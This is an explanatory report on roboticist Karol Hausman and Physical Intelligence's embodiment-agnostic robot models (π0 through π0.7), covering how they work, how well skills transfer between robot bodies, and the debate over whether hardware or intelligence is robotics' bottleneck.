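# Karol Hausman on one robot brain for many bodies, and his doubts about building humanoids first

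## Who is Karol Hausman, and what is a robot brain for many bodies?

Karol Hausman is a Polish roboticist and the chief executive of Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that he and six others founded in 2024 to train AI models that control robots. The company wants one model that can run many kinds of robots from any manufacturer, from a single arm bolted to a table to a pair of arms on wheels. It does not make robots itself. Hausman thinks robotics lacks intelligence more than it lacks good hardware, so he believes a company should work on a general "brain" before it commits to one body. He disagrees with the approach of companies that began with a humanoid, a robot shaped like a person, and are building the AI to fit it.

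Roboticists call a robot's body (its arms, joints, grippers, base and sensors) its embodiment. An embodiment-agnostic model is designed to work on many different bodies. Physical Intelligence builds robot foundation models. Each is a single large model, trained on data from many tasks and robots, that serves as the starting point for many uses.

### From pushing objects to language models

Hausman grew up in a small town in Poland and became interested in robots through *Star Wars*, according to the podcast The Generalist, which interviewed him. He studied in Warsaw and Munich and finished a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California in 2018. In a Google Research biography, he says he has tested his work on quadrotors, robotic arms and humanoids, so he has used the kind of robot he has doubts about. His early papers were largely about what he calls interactive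 perception, in which a robot pushes or grips things to make sense of what its cameras pick up. Partway through the doctorate, he heard a lecture by Sergey Levine, a robot-learning researcher at Berkeley, and switched his research to deep learning.

He then worked at Google on robots that learn from data, and taught at Stanford as an adjunct professor. In 2022 and 2023, he and his colleagues began connecting robots to language models, which is the work most relevant to this report.

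The first result was SayCan, presented in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), a paper for which Hausman was one of three contact authors. A language model is trained on plenty of text about cleaning up spills, but it has no information about which robot is in the room. When asked for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot does not have. SayCan addresses this by multiplying two probabilities. The language model estimates how likely a given skill, such as "pick up the sponge", is to be a sensible next step. A separately trained network, the value function, estimates from the current camera view how likely the robot is to complete that skill. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, and the calculation starts again.

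For example, suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but no sponge is in view. The value function then gives picking one up a 0.05 chance of success and finding one 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.03 for picking up and 0.27 for finding, so the robot looks for a sponge. Ahn and colleagues tried the method on 101 tasks in a real kitchen, using a mobile manipulator, a robot with one or more arms on a moving base, usually wheeled. Adding the value functions nearly doubled performance compared with language models without them.

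SayCan's language model only chose from a fixed list of short skills, while other networks moved the arm. In 2023, Hausman and a large Google team published RT-2, which trained a model that already handled web images and text to output robot actions as well. The result was a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview by one of the company's investors, Hausman recalls that engineers first tried and failed to write rules for every situation. They then split the work into perception, planning and control and trained each part separately, but this approach failed where the parts connected. Training a single network to turn camera pixels into movements removed those connections but required enormous amounts of data, and such networks still failed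 at tasks that required common sense. Starting from a model pretrained on the internet supplied some of that common sense without a robot having to experience everything first.

Physical Intelligence came out of this group. Five of its seven founders are on the RT-2 author list: Hausman, Levine, Chelsea Finn of Stanford, and Brian Ichter and Quan Vuong of Google. The other two are Lachy Groom, an investor and former executive at the payments company Stripe, and Adnan Esmail, who came from the defense company Anduril. The company started with $70 million. In his first public interview about it, Bloomberg's *Physical Intelligence Is Building a Brain for Robots*, Hausman described its aim as "a universal model that can power any robot or any physical device". The founders planned to buy a variety of robots and train on them.

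### How the model turns a picture into a movement

π0.7 (pronounced "pi"), which the company published in April 2026, is a good example because its designers described the parts in detail. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, put its size at about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Some 860 million of them, roughly a sixth, belong to the part that produces movement.

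When a two-armed robot is about to peel vegetables, the model receives images from up to four cameras: one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear. Each camera can also supply a few earlier frames, a second apart, which gives the model a short memory. The model also receives the robot's joint positions and text. The text includes the task ("peel vegetables"), the immediate step ("pick up the peeler") and labels for speed, quality and whether the robot is making a mistake.

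Those labels are there because the training data varies in quality. Much of it comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot directly, to do a task or to record how it goes. But Ai and colleagues also used clumsy demonstrations, failures, recordings of earlier models and videos of people. A model that treated all of this as equally worth copying would learn mediocre behavior. With the labels, it can learn what poor work looks like without reproducing it. When the model is in use, the operators always set quality to five, the top score, and mistakes to "false".

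All of this goes first to the backbone, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that began as Gemma 3, one of Google's openly available models. Gemma 3 had already learned what a peeler is from images and text. The backbone converts the images, words and joint positions into a common format, long lists of numbers that the rest of the system can use.

The smaller network, the "action expert", reads those lists and produces an action chunk, a run of 50 consecutive movement commands. Earlier VLAs mostly output movements the way a chatbot outputs words, one unit at a time from a fixed vocabulary. The company's first model, described in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), instead used a method called flow matching, because fast and delicate work needs smooth values at up to 50 commands a second. π0.7 also uses flow matching.

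Flow matching starts with random numbers and moves them, in a few steps, toward a sensible chunk. In training, the designers blend a recorded movement with noise,

noisy movement = τ × recorded movement + (1 − τ) × noise,

where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the clean recording), and the network learns which direction leads from the blend back to the recording. In use it begins at pure noise and follows the directions it has learned. Consider a single number in the chunk, an elbow position whose right value is 0.8, and suppose the random start is −0.2. A perfect network would output a direction of 1.0, and since π0.7 takes five steps, the value would go to 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and finally 0.8. The random start is useful because there is often more than one good movement. A gripper can pass a cup on the left or on the right, and a model that averaged the two would hit the cup.

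On most of the company's robots, a chunk of 50 commands lasts one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new chunk computed from newer images, so it can react when a carrot rolls away. A simple controller on each robot turns the target positions into motor effort.

Two optional components can be added to this model. One, built on the same architecture, splits a broad order such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door", though a person can do this instead. The other generates an image of what the cameras should show a few seconds later, which serves as a visual target. Ai and colleagues call this image generator lightweight, but it is based on an image model with 14 billion parameters. When it is running, the 5 billion figure covers only the smaller part of the system.

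### One network, different bodies

A network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, but the number of joints varies from robot to robot. Black and colleagues solved this simply by giving every robot 18 slots, because the largest robot in their data needed 18 numbers to describe a movement. Twelve were for its two arms, which had six joints each, two for its grippers, three for the directions its base could move, and one for a torso that slid up and down. Smaller robots fill the slots they need, and the rest are set to zero. The model also has three slots for camera images and ignores any that are empty.

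For example, the company trained on the UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints and a gripper, using both single arms and pairs.

| | One-armed UR5e | Two-armed UR5e |
|---|---|---|
| Joints | 6 | 12 |
| Grippers | 1 | 2 |
| Slots in use | 7 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Slots holding zero | 11 | 4 |
| Camera images | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Useful numbers in a 50-step chunk | 350 of 900 | 700 of 900 |

If both robots are told to put a cup in a bin, the same network with the same parameters produces a grid of 50 rows and 18 columns for each. The one-armed robot needs seven of the columns and the two-armed robot needs fourteen. Neither robot needs its own output layer, and an engineer does not have to rewrite the model to add a second arm.

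Padding only makes the format uniform, so the network has to learn from examples what each slot does on each machine. If the numbers fill the slots in order, the seventh controls the gripper on a UR5e but a joint on a Franka, a seven-joint arm also in the training set. Even when two arms have matching joints, the same angles put the hand in different places if one arm is longer. π0.7 can partly avoid this problem. A word in the prompt switches it from commanding joints to commanding the gripper's position, and ordinary geometry software then calculates the joint angles for that arm.

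The mix of data also matters, because a model trained mostly on one robot will mostly learn to control that robot. Black and colleagues had 797 million time steps from two-armed robots and 106 million from one-armed ones, plus public datasets. They weighted each pairing of task and robot by its number of samples raised to the power 0.43, so a pairing with 100 times as much data as another gets only about seven times the weight.

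Everyone hopes such training will produce cross-embodiment transfer, in which a model uses what it learned on one robot body to perform a task on another. In the most demanding version, called zero-shot, the robot attempts the task without any training data for that exact combination of task and robot or setting. More often, the general model is fine-tuned, meaning it is trained further on data for one task or robot. For π0, fine-tuning took about five hours of data for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest.

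"Many bodies" also covers a narrower range than the phrase suggests. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 only on manipulators with two-finger grippers, and the mobile ones had moving bases rather than legs. The company works mainly on manipulation, which is handling objects, rather than locomotion, which is moving the robot's own body from place to place. A humanoid with jointed fingers and two legs would need far more than 18 slots and would also have to balance. The range is widening in other directions. One partner in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) is a firm whose wheel loader scoops material into a dump truck with nobody in the cab.

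### What to sell

A company that wants useful robots can sell a model for many machines and leave the hardware to others, or it can build one robot and its AI together. A humanoid-first strategy means taking the second approach with a human-shaped robot.

A general model is worth paying for only if training on data from other people's robots saves the customer work. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024), the company's announcement of its first model, argued that a generalist would need only a little data from each robot and each application. If that's wrong, every customer has to collect data from scratch. A company that builds its own robot doesn't need a model that transfers between bodies, but it has to make and sell the robot.

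The idea of selling shared software for robots is old, and its history gives investors reason for caution. Bloomberg recalled Willow Garage, founded in 2006 to write general-purpose software that many robots could share. Many developers adopted the software, but robots did not become much more capable, and the company wound down in 2014. However, its product was a set of basic functions rather than a model that learns from data.

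Physical Intelligence has chosen the general model. In October 2026 it opened its latest models to outside developers for use on their own robots, though Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, relayed a Bloomberg report that it still had no revenue. Figure builds humanoids for warehouses and factories, and the AI that runs them. Tesla is doing the same with Optimus and plans to do so on a far larger scale. Palihapitiya (2026), in *Physical AI*, reports that early production has begun on a line designed for a million robots a year. At 1X, which makes the humanoid NEO, an in-house team builds the AI. Jang, who assembled that team, had earlier co-led the Google group that produced SayCan.

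## Why does Hausman say intelligence, and not the body, is the bottleneck?

In an interview that Sequoia Capital published in January 2026, the firm's Sonya Huang asked Hausman why Physical Intelligence builds a model when so many other companies build a robot. Hausman answered that a lack of intelligence has always held robotics back. More than a decade ago, he said, robots could already clean an entire house if a person teleoperated them. He concluded that the machines were physically capable of the work but lacked the intelligence to do it on their own.

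### What a teleoperated robot proves

The argument compares a person and software controlling the same robot. Suppose a person can load a dishwasher by steering a two-armed robot, but the best available software drops the plates when it controls the same arms. The arms can't be the cause of the failure, because they worked when the person steered them.

Hausman's co-founder Sergey Levine has reasoned this way for years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sergey Levine*, he said there was a very large gap between what robot hardware can physically do and what robots do on their own, citing a 2004 Stanford video of a prototype robot. He gave a better example in The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, a 2026 interview. Tony Zhao, the lead author of a paper Levine co-wrote, set up pairs of hobbyist arms that cost around $7,000. A person moved one pair while the other copied the motion, and Zhao trained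 a fairly simple model on the recordings. The model could do many of the tasks itself, such as replacing the batteries in a remote control and putting a shoe on a mannequin's foot. People had thought such tasks needed very sophisticated hardware. This is stronger evidence than a teleoperated cleaning session, because software eventually controlled the same arms that a person had.

However, a teleoperated success only shows that a machine can do that task, at the operator's pace, for as long as the session lasts. It is little evidence that the robot would be worth buying. Suppose a pair of arms costs $7,000 and works 2,000 hours a year. If the arms last three years, they cost about $1.17 an hour. If the software fails every ten minutes, and a worker paid $20 an hour spends five minutes fixing each failure, the failures cost $10 an hour. Better software is then worth far more than cheaper arms,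 as Hausman would expect. But if the arms wear out after three months, which an afternoon of teleoperation wouldn't reveal, they cost $14 an hour, and hardware is the bigger problem.

Cost is an obstacle. Palihapitiya cites Anthropic research that found robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of US work time. Better software would lower the cost of each finished task, but so would cheaper and longer-lasting machines, so this figure doesn't show whether software or hardware matters more.

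Teleoperation also leaves out most of the sense of touch. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, points out that there is no good standard way to pass forces from the robot's wrists back to the operator. Operators also struggle to do much with robot fingers beyond opening and closing them. Folding towels works despite these limits because the operator can see whether the grip is good, and an error of a centimeter or more does no harm. So a house-cleaning robot is decent evidence about cleaning and folding, but weaker evidence about jobs that people do by feel. Still, the operators in those sessions got the house clean with little or no sense of touch.

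### Humanoids, hands and grippers

Hausman has said little in public about humanoids. He often argues in general terms that the brain matters more than the body, as he did with The Generalist and in *Physical Intelligence*, a talk for the investment firm Peak XV, but neither host lists humanoids among the topics. His clearest remarks on them came when Huang praised the hand of Tesla's Optimus and wondered whether jobs such as dicing an onion were only now becoming possible because of hardware like that.

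Hausman agreed that humanoid hardware has improved a lot, and said that dexterous hands are "much better now than they were even a few years ago". But he said this doesn't address the bottleneck. In his view, robots with simple grippers could already have chopped vegetables or cooked if they had been intelligent enough. More complex hardware might let a robot do more, but the robot would still lack intelligence. Huang suggested that hardware may raise the limit on what robots can do, but that robots haven't yet reached a basic level of ability. Hausman agreed, and added that even simple robots don't yet perform at the level of a human operator.

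So he disagrees with humanoid companies about what to work on first. He doesn't say that humanoids will fail, or that a gripper can do everything a hand can. He hasn't ruled out selling robots, either. When Huang asked what Physical Intelligence would sell, Hausman said the company didn't know yet and mentioned models, complete products and robots as possibilities.

The vegetable example is plausible, but Hausman didn't name a robot that had done it. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* lists chopping vegetables among the simple tasks AI-powered robots still struggle with. That fits his view, but it also fits the view that robots need better hands. A person chopping an onion by controlling a pair of pincer grippers would be better evidence.

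One good reason to start with the simpler hand is that the model has less to learn and the operator who records its training data has less to control. A two-finger gripper needs one number, for how far to open, while a hand with 20 independently driven joints would need 20. Other hardware also makes control easier. Brooks describes how suction cups and soft shipping packages developed together, until a suction cup became the quickest and easiest way to pick up a parcel, so nobody had to teach those robots a clever grasp. That solution works for parcels but not for a sink full of dishes.

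Hausman didn't compare wheels with legs in the Sequoia interview. The closest source is TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), which summarizes an interview with Hausman and Lachy Groom without separating the two speakers. According to the summary, mobile manipulators working in homes supplied only a small share of the data behind π0.5, Physical Intelligence's 2025 model for unfamiliar homes. Stationary arms in offices and video from the internet also contributed. If that is right, a company can collect much of its data without sending expensive robots into thousands of houses, though how well skills transfer from one body to another has to be tested by experiment.

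Levine has gone further than Hausman on the shape of robots. He told The Peterman Post that it is a mistake to think of robots as "mechanical people". Early computer scientists might have imagined room-sized machines running a country, he said, but people ended up with small computers in their cars and refrigerators. He expects physical AI to spread similarly, with a little of it in many everyday things.

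### Cheap arms

Levine also gave the best-known figures for the company's hardware, to a TechCrunch reporter for the January 2026 article *Physical Intelligence, Stripe veteran Lachy Groom's latest bet*. The arms in the company's office sell for about $3,500 each, which Levine said includes "an enormous markup". He said the materials would cost less than $1,000 if the company made the arms itself, and that a few years ago a roboticist would have been shocked that such arms could do anything at all.

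This supports Hausman's argument, because the arms have improved much less than the software. But an arm is only part of the price of a robot. A mobile manipulator needs two arms, a base, cameras and a computer, and someone has to repair it. In the same article, Groom called hardware the most challenging part of the company's work. It breaks, arrives late and holds up tests, and complicates everything to do with safety. Levine told The Peterman Post that hardware is "in many ways" good enough, but also that a better supply of reliable, low-cost hardware would be a big deal for American robotics.

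These statements are compatible if "bottleneck" means the thing that most limits what a robot can do. A company can spend much of its time on hardware even if hardware isn't the reason its robots can't tidy a bedroom.

### Why he won't choose one job

Hausman's second reason for putting the brain first comes from the history of robotics companies. A start-up begins with a grand vision of a general-purpose technology, develops it for a while, and then picks an application. To solve one customer's particular problem, it cuts corners and writes special solutions. Before long, he said, it is a company that makes warehouse picking robots "and that's it".

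Levine argues that a company focused on one narrow job may not even do that job well. In the 1990s, some engineers hoped to make cars drive themselves by putting magnetic sensors along highways, which would have avoided the hard parts of the problem. This might have worked 99% of the time, but not when someone stepped into the road. He thinks warehouse robots face similar exceptions, so their makers would do better to train them on a wide range of tasks, even putting away silverware in kitchens, than on warehouse work alone. He admits that people who work in warehouse automation find this bizarre.

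Some investors have backed the opposite approach. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $1.7 billion investment in Atoms, Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick's industrial AI company. According to Palihapitiya, Kalanick thinks industrial work needs machines built for one specialized job. A factory that repeats one movement all day has little use for a robot that can do other tasks.

Waiting also has a downside. Groom told TechCrunch that he gives investors no timeline for making money. Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company that is also building one brain for many kinds of robot, didn't wait, and says it earned about $30 million within a few months in 2025 from security, warehouses and manufacturing. It is too early to tell whether Skild can stay general while serving those customers, but if it does, Hausman's trap is avoidable.

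Hausman can't put off deploying robots commercially forever, because his plan depends on robots that do paid work. He expects them to become the largest source of training data, much larger than the internet, at a cost that is "basically negative" because the robots would earn money as they learned. To get that data without getting stuck on one task or in one place, the company has to spread its robots across many of both. It had begun deploying them by the time of the Sequoia interview, with one robot folding cardboard boxes for a chocolate maker.

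The trap is a weak objection to humanoid companies, though. Huang had asked about cooking robots, household helpers and humanoids together, and Hausman replied by criticizing robots designed for a single task or application. That criticism fits a cooking robot, but Figure's chief executive, whom Brooks quotes, wants "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". Hausman's criticism would apply to Figure only if a single body narrows the AI in the way that a single customer does, and he didn't argue that in the interview.

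### Walking is a different problem

Humanoids have become very good at running, dancing and doing backflips, but Hausman thinks housework is a different problem. When a robot learns to walk, he says, most of the difficulty is in modeling its own body. Engineers can build an accurate simulation of that one robot, let it practice there, and then move the result to the real machine. They only have to do this once.

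Handling objects is harder because the objects react. Moving a hand is fairly easy, but the robot also has to predict what will happen when the hand touches something. A sponge squashes, a sheet crumples, and a full glass spills if the robot tips it. To train a robot for this in simulation, engineers would have to model everything it might touch. Hausman thinks this is why training in simulation has worked for walking but so far not for manipulation.

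His colleague Tobi Springenberg gave an example from the robot's work folding boxes for the chocolate maker. The robot folded the flat cardboard sheets well until a new shipment arrived with poor perforations. These sheets stuck together, so the robot sometimes had two on the table. A programmer writing a simulator would probably have supplied one clean sheet at a time, and the robot would never have encountered the problem. On the real job, it could learn to separate the sheets and push the spare one back.

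Levine makes the same distinction. A robot doing a backflip on flat ground mostly has to control its own body, while a robot picking up a coffee cup has to understand what is around it. So a video of a humanoid doing acrobatics is weak evidence that it could clear a table. Humanoid companies may also be making good progress on handling objects, but they have to show that separately.

Hausman's division is a little too simple. A foot also touches things, and a robot on a staircase or loose gravel can't know exactly what it will step on. A humanoid that lifts a heavy box has to balance and handle the box at the same time. Walking also adds a safety problem. Holson told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that a legged robot needs to move fast and hard to catch itself, and falls over if it loses power. He prefers robots with arms and a head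 on a wheeled base, which he calls centaurs.

### Can a robot do without touch?

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, has made the best-known case that today's robots lack something physical. Writing in autumn 2025, he mainly criticized Figure and Tesla, which were training humanoids on videos of people using their hands. But his argument applies to any robot that works by sight alone.

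He describes an experiment from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took about four times as long. A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger.

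Brooks argues that AI learned speech and images so well because engineers already knew how to record, store and replay sound and pictures in a form that kept what people need. Nobody has done this for touch, so a model trained on video never receives much of the information that a person's hand uses, and more video won't supply it. An MIT professor in Liao (2026), *Physical AI's next hurdle is not walking, but grasping*, similarly argues that the central challenge is touch, force and real-world control, not simply bigger models.

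If Brooks is right, part of the bottleneck is in the body and Hausman is wrong about that part, since no amount of intelligence can use a signal it doesn't receive. But the match experiment also offers some support for Hausman, because the woman did light the match. She had a human brain, could still feel with the rest of her hand, and made up for her numb fingertips by taking longer.

Holson, who works with Brooks at the robotics company Robust AI, proposed a more direct test in September 2025. His "Humanoid Olympic Games" consisted of 15 household tasks, which he demonstrated himself. He picked tasks he thought current methods couldn't manage. Spreading peanut butter and wiping glass seemed to need a sense of force, and handling a key or turning a sock the right way out seemed to need a hand with many fingers. Brooks cited the list in his article as a sample of what humanoids would have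 to do.

Within about three months, Physical Intelligence's robots had done 11 of the 15 tasks. The robots weren't humanoids. They used cameras and pincer grippers, and Holson learned on a visit that they had no force sensing. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as saying, "I was wrong on all those counts". Physical Intelligence presented the attempt as a response to Moravec's paradox, the observation that playing chess is easy for machines but picking up a chess piece is hard.

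Holson explains that a camera on the wrist lets the robot see forces indirectly. The rubber on its fingers bends when it grips something. When it spreads peanut butter, the knife dips and the bread squashes, and the model can learn from the pictures how hard it is pressing. This doesn't always work. Springenberg recalled that the company's coffee-making robot pressed down the ground coffee so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. A force sensor might have prevented the mistake, but the robot learned to be gentler after people corrected it in 30 to 50 attempts.

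The result is strong evidence against the claim that these particular tasks require touch, but weaker evidence that robots can do without touch in general. Holson says that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step toward handling such changes seems to take ten times as much data. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demo video may show the one success in 100 attempts. Hausman makes much the same complaint about robot videos, including his own company's. Holson still considers it an open question whether cameras are enough, but touch sensors are expensive and delicate, and for now they lag far behind cameras.

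### What software can't change

Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, has a different objection. He accepts that AI matters but thinks people have begun to treat hardware as a commodity. In Agility Robotics' *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware*, which also appeared in *Science Robotics* in August 2026, he calls AI "just software trapped behind the physics of the hardware it's running on". Hurst owns a stake in Agility, so he has a commercial interest in hardware, as Hausman does in models.

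He uses "physics" to mean properties such as friction in the joints, the weight a motor has to swing, and how far a limb gives when pushed. Two arms can look identical, yet a stiff, heavy one will hit a table hard while a light, springy one will give way. Software can slow the stiff arm beforehand, but it can't make steel springy. Hurst says industrial robots follow a precise path better than any person, but people are far better at work that needs a soft touch, such as assembly. He doesn't think software alone will close that gap.

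Physical Intelligence's own design illustrates his point. On most of its robots, π0.7 switches to a new chunk of movements every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. If the gripper bumps into a cup between switches, the arm's mechanics and simple built-in controller respond first, and the large model responds later.

Hausman could reply that a human operator works through the same joints and friction. If a person can get a particular arm to fold a shirt, the arm's mechanics don't rule out folding shirts, and any remaining failure comes from the software. That seems right, but only for tasks that someone has actually done with that arm, at a useful speed and for long enough to matter. When operators fail, the hardware may be inadequate, or they may not be getting enough feedback. Practice can also improve a robot beyond what it learns from demonstrations. Springenberg said that practice on real jobs more than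 doubled the rate at which the company's robots worked, compared with a model trained only on human demonstrations.

Hurst's objection is strongest for hands. He expects robot fingers to run on tendons, with the motors in the forearm, because that is the most efficient way to get a strong grip from a thin finger. But tendons wear out, and he thinks owners will have to replace them like the soles of shoes. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. A company that needs such fingers has a hardware problem, however good its model is. Physical Intelligence has avoided this problem so far by using pincers.

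## Does a skill learned on one robot carry over to another?

In 2024, Hausman told *Wired* that he wanted to "breathe intelligence into a robot just by connecting it to our model". Taken literally, this means the model could run a robot it had never controlled before, without any new training data. Physical Intelligence's models can't do that yet. But adding data from other robots has made a robot better at chores it was already trained on, and one robot has folded shirts when all the folding data came from other robots.

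### Pooling the recordings

Training a model on data from many robots could improve it or make it worse. In 2023, a large group of laboratories pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot into a dataset, Open X-Embodiment, and trained shared models on it. Hausman, Levine and Finn were among the paper's authors. Physical Intelligence later used the dataset in training π0.5, its model for unfamiliar homes.

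Black, Brown and colleagues report in *π0.5* that the company had only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile manipulators doing household tasks, from about 100 homes. These supplied 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from arms fixed to surfaces in other homes, various laboratory robots, and sources such as captioned images on the web. The 2.4% figure slightly overstates the robot's reliance on other data, because a second phase dropped the data from laboratory robots and concentrated on mobile manipulators and the fixed arms in homes.

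To find out which data mattered, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model with parts of the mixture left out. In mock homes, they tested each version ten times on each of four chores, such as making a bed and putting dishes in a sink. Leaving out either the fixed arms or the laboratory robots made the results significantly worse, and leaving out both made them even worse. Without the web data, the robot did about as well at the chores but was worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object.

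They also trained a model on mobile manipulator recordings from the test homes, without the other sources. It did significantly worse than the full model, which was trained on no data from those homes, so the other sources helped more than recordings from the test homes did.

Part of that benefit may come from the variety of homes in the data rather than from the different robot bodies. The fixed arms were light and easy to carry, so the company took them to a wider range of homes, and removing their data also removed many views of kitchens. The variety of homes can't explain why the laboratory data helped, though, since those robots mostly worked at simple tabletops.

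All of these tests used mobile manipulators that had plenty of their own data. They are good evidence that recordings from other robots can supplement a robot's own, but they don't show whether a robot could learn from other robots' recordings alone.

### Folding a shirt with heavier arms

The π0.7 experiments of April 2026 came closer to answering that question. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on small two-armed robots. Ai and colleagues tested whether the model could fold a T-shirt with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, for which they had collected no laundry-folding data. The UR5e arms are much longer and heavier, stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and are hard for operators to control precisely.

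Each trial began with a shirt lying flat. The robot earned a point for each of three folds that lined up to within five inches, and up to three more for the quality of the finished shirt. A trial counted as a success only if the robot earned all six points. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its trials and averaged 85.6% task progress, which gives credit for partly finished work.

For comparison, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of experience across all its robots. They knew the small robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without practice, for 30 trials in total. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and averaged 90.9% progress.

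The two success rates are nearly identical, but the comparison is imprecise. Twenty-four successes in 30 trials would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%, so 80.6% can't be a simple share of 30. Ai and colleagues don't say how many trials the model had. If it also had 30, a score of 80% would be compatible with a true success rate from about 63% to 90%. The model did about as well as skilled people trying something for the first time. That is a high standard for a robot, but the operators would probably have improved with practice.

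π0.7 also moved differently on the UR5e, rather than replaying the movements recorded on the small robot. When folding with the small robot, operators often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 came straight down, which suits the position of the larger arms. To put shirts into a grocery bag, the small robot had used one arm to hold the bag open and the other to fill it, but a single UR5e reached over and dropped the shirts in.

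The skill transferred even though the experiments used joint commands rather than commands for the gripper's position. They used joint commands because position commands had given earlier models no clear advantage.

The 80% result is for the version of π0.7 that uses the optional image generator, whose pictures can show how the larger grippers might hold the cloth. Ai and colleagues found that these images improved folding significantly, but they show the scores without images, and those of earlier models, only as bars in a chart. Generating each set of images takes 1.25 seconds on four of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips, and π0.7 itself needs another chip, so the full system is expensive to run on a shirt-folding robot.

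The company's other transfer tests suggest that newer models cope better with large differences between robots:

| Task | Robots that supplied the task's data | Robot in the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several kinds | Small two-armed robot | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack; stacking food containers | Two-armed UR5e | Small two-armed robot | π0.5 did very poorly; π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
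| Putting shirts in a bag | Small two-armed robot | One-armed UR5e | π0.7 did significantly better than earlier models |
| Folding towels and shirts | Small two-armed robot | Two-armed UR5e | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with generated images |

However, π0.7 had already trained on UR5e data for other tasks, just not for shirt folding. Ai and colleagues do describe the two-armed version as one of the least represented robots in the training set, but Hausman's 2024 standard would require the model to fold the shirt with arms it had never controlled.

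Even so, this kind of transfer would let a company record demonstrations on cheap, light arms that are easy to steer, and then use the skill on industrial arms that can carry more. The company would still have to accept more failures. Ai and colleagues put success at 60–80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot, and often above 90% for familiar tasks.

### Robots the model has never controlled

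Results are much worse when the robot is unfamiliar. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a different way of training models for zero-shot transfer, compared several existing models on robots including a Kinova arm and a two-finger arm called YAM. It found that π0.5-Base and two other models "consistently fail to produce meaningful motions" on any of the robots. A re-creation of π0 did move toward its targets, but not accurately. When YAM was supposed to pull out a tissue, it often overshot and grabbed the box.

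This comparison is the most direct evidence against the idea that connecting a robot is enough, but it didn't test Physical Intelligence's best work. It used π0.5-Base, a starting point for fine-tuning that few people would put on a new robot as it is. The people who designed the comparison were also promoting a competing method, and they published their results two months before π0.7 came out.

A model may fail on a new robot because it can't distinguish that robot from another. The *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with two arms, Piper and Piper-X, that have the same cameras and number of joints but different joint arrangements. Like the shirt-folding experiment, the test paired a known robot with tasks for which the model had no data from that robot. A standard π model receives inputs of the same size from both arms, with no explicit description of either, so it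 might send Piper-X a movement suited only to Piper. HoloBrain also receives a description of the robot's joints and how they connect.

If this diagnosis is right, more varied training data may not solve the problem efficiently. An engineer already knows the length of every part of a new arm, so making a network infer it from pictures seems wasteful. But giving the network those lengths would still fit Hausman's approach, since one network would control all the robots.

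Another approach is to transfer what a task looks like without the movements. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) did this with a model that predicts video along with actions. The researchers added 10 to 20 minutes of video, with no movement data, of a two-armed YAM robot doing tasks that their target robot, made by AgiBot, had never done. The AgiBot robot's average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4%. The gain is substantial for so little data, but both robots had two arms and simple grippers, and the AgiBot robot had its own data for other tasks. The generated images in π0.7 may help for a similar reason, since a picture of a folded shirt is much the same whichever robot folded it.

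### Tests outside the company

Other laboratories have tested π0 and π0.5 extensively, though mostly for something other than transfer. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of real-world trials. Evaluators at seven institutions chose their own tasks and scenes, ran two models one after the other without knowing which was which, and picked the better one. They made 612 of these comparisons and also scored the other five models on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials.

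A version of π0 called π0-FAST-DROID ranked first. But every trial used the same kind of robot, a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper, and the π0 models had been fine-tuned on a large dataset from that robot. Atreya and colleagues list testing across different bodies as future work. The study also wasn't fully independent, since Levine and Finn were co-authors, although blind testing makes it hard to favor a model. All seven models were built on either π0 or PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model, so π0 was compared with closely related models.

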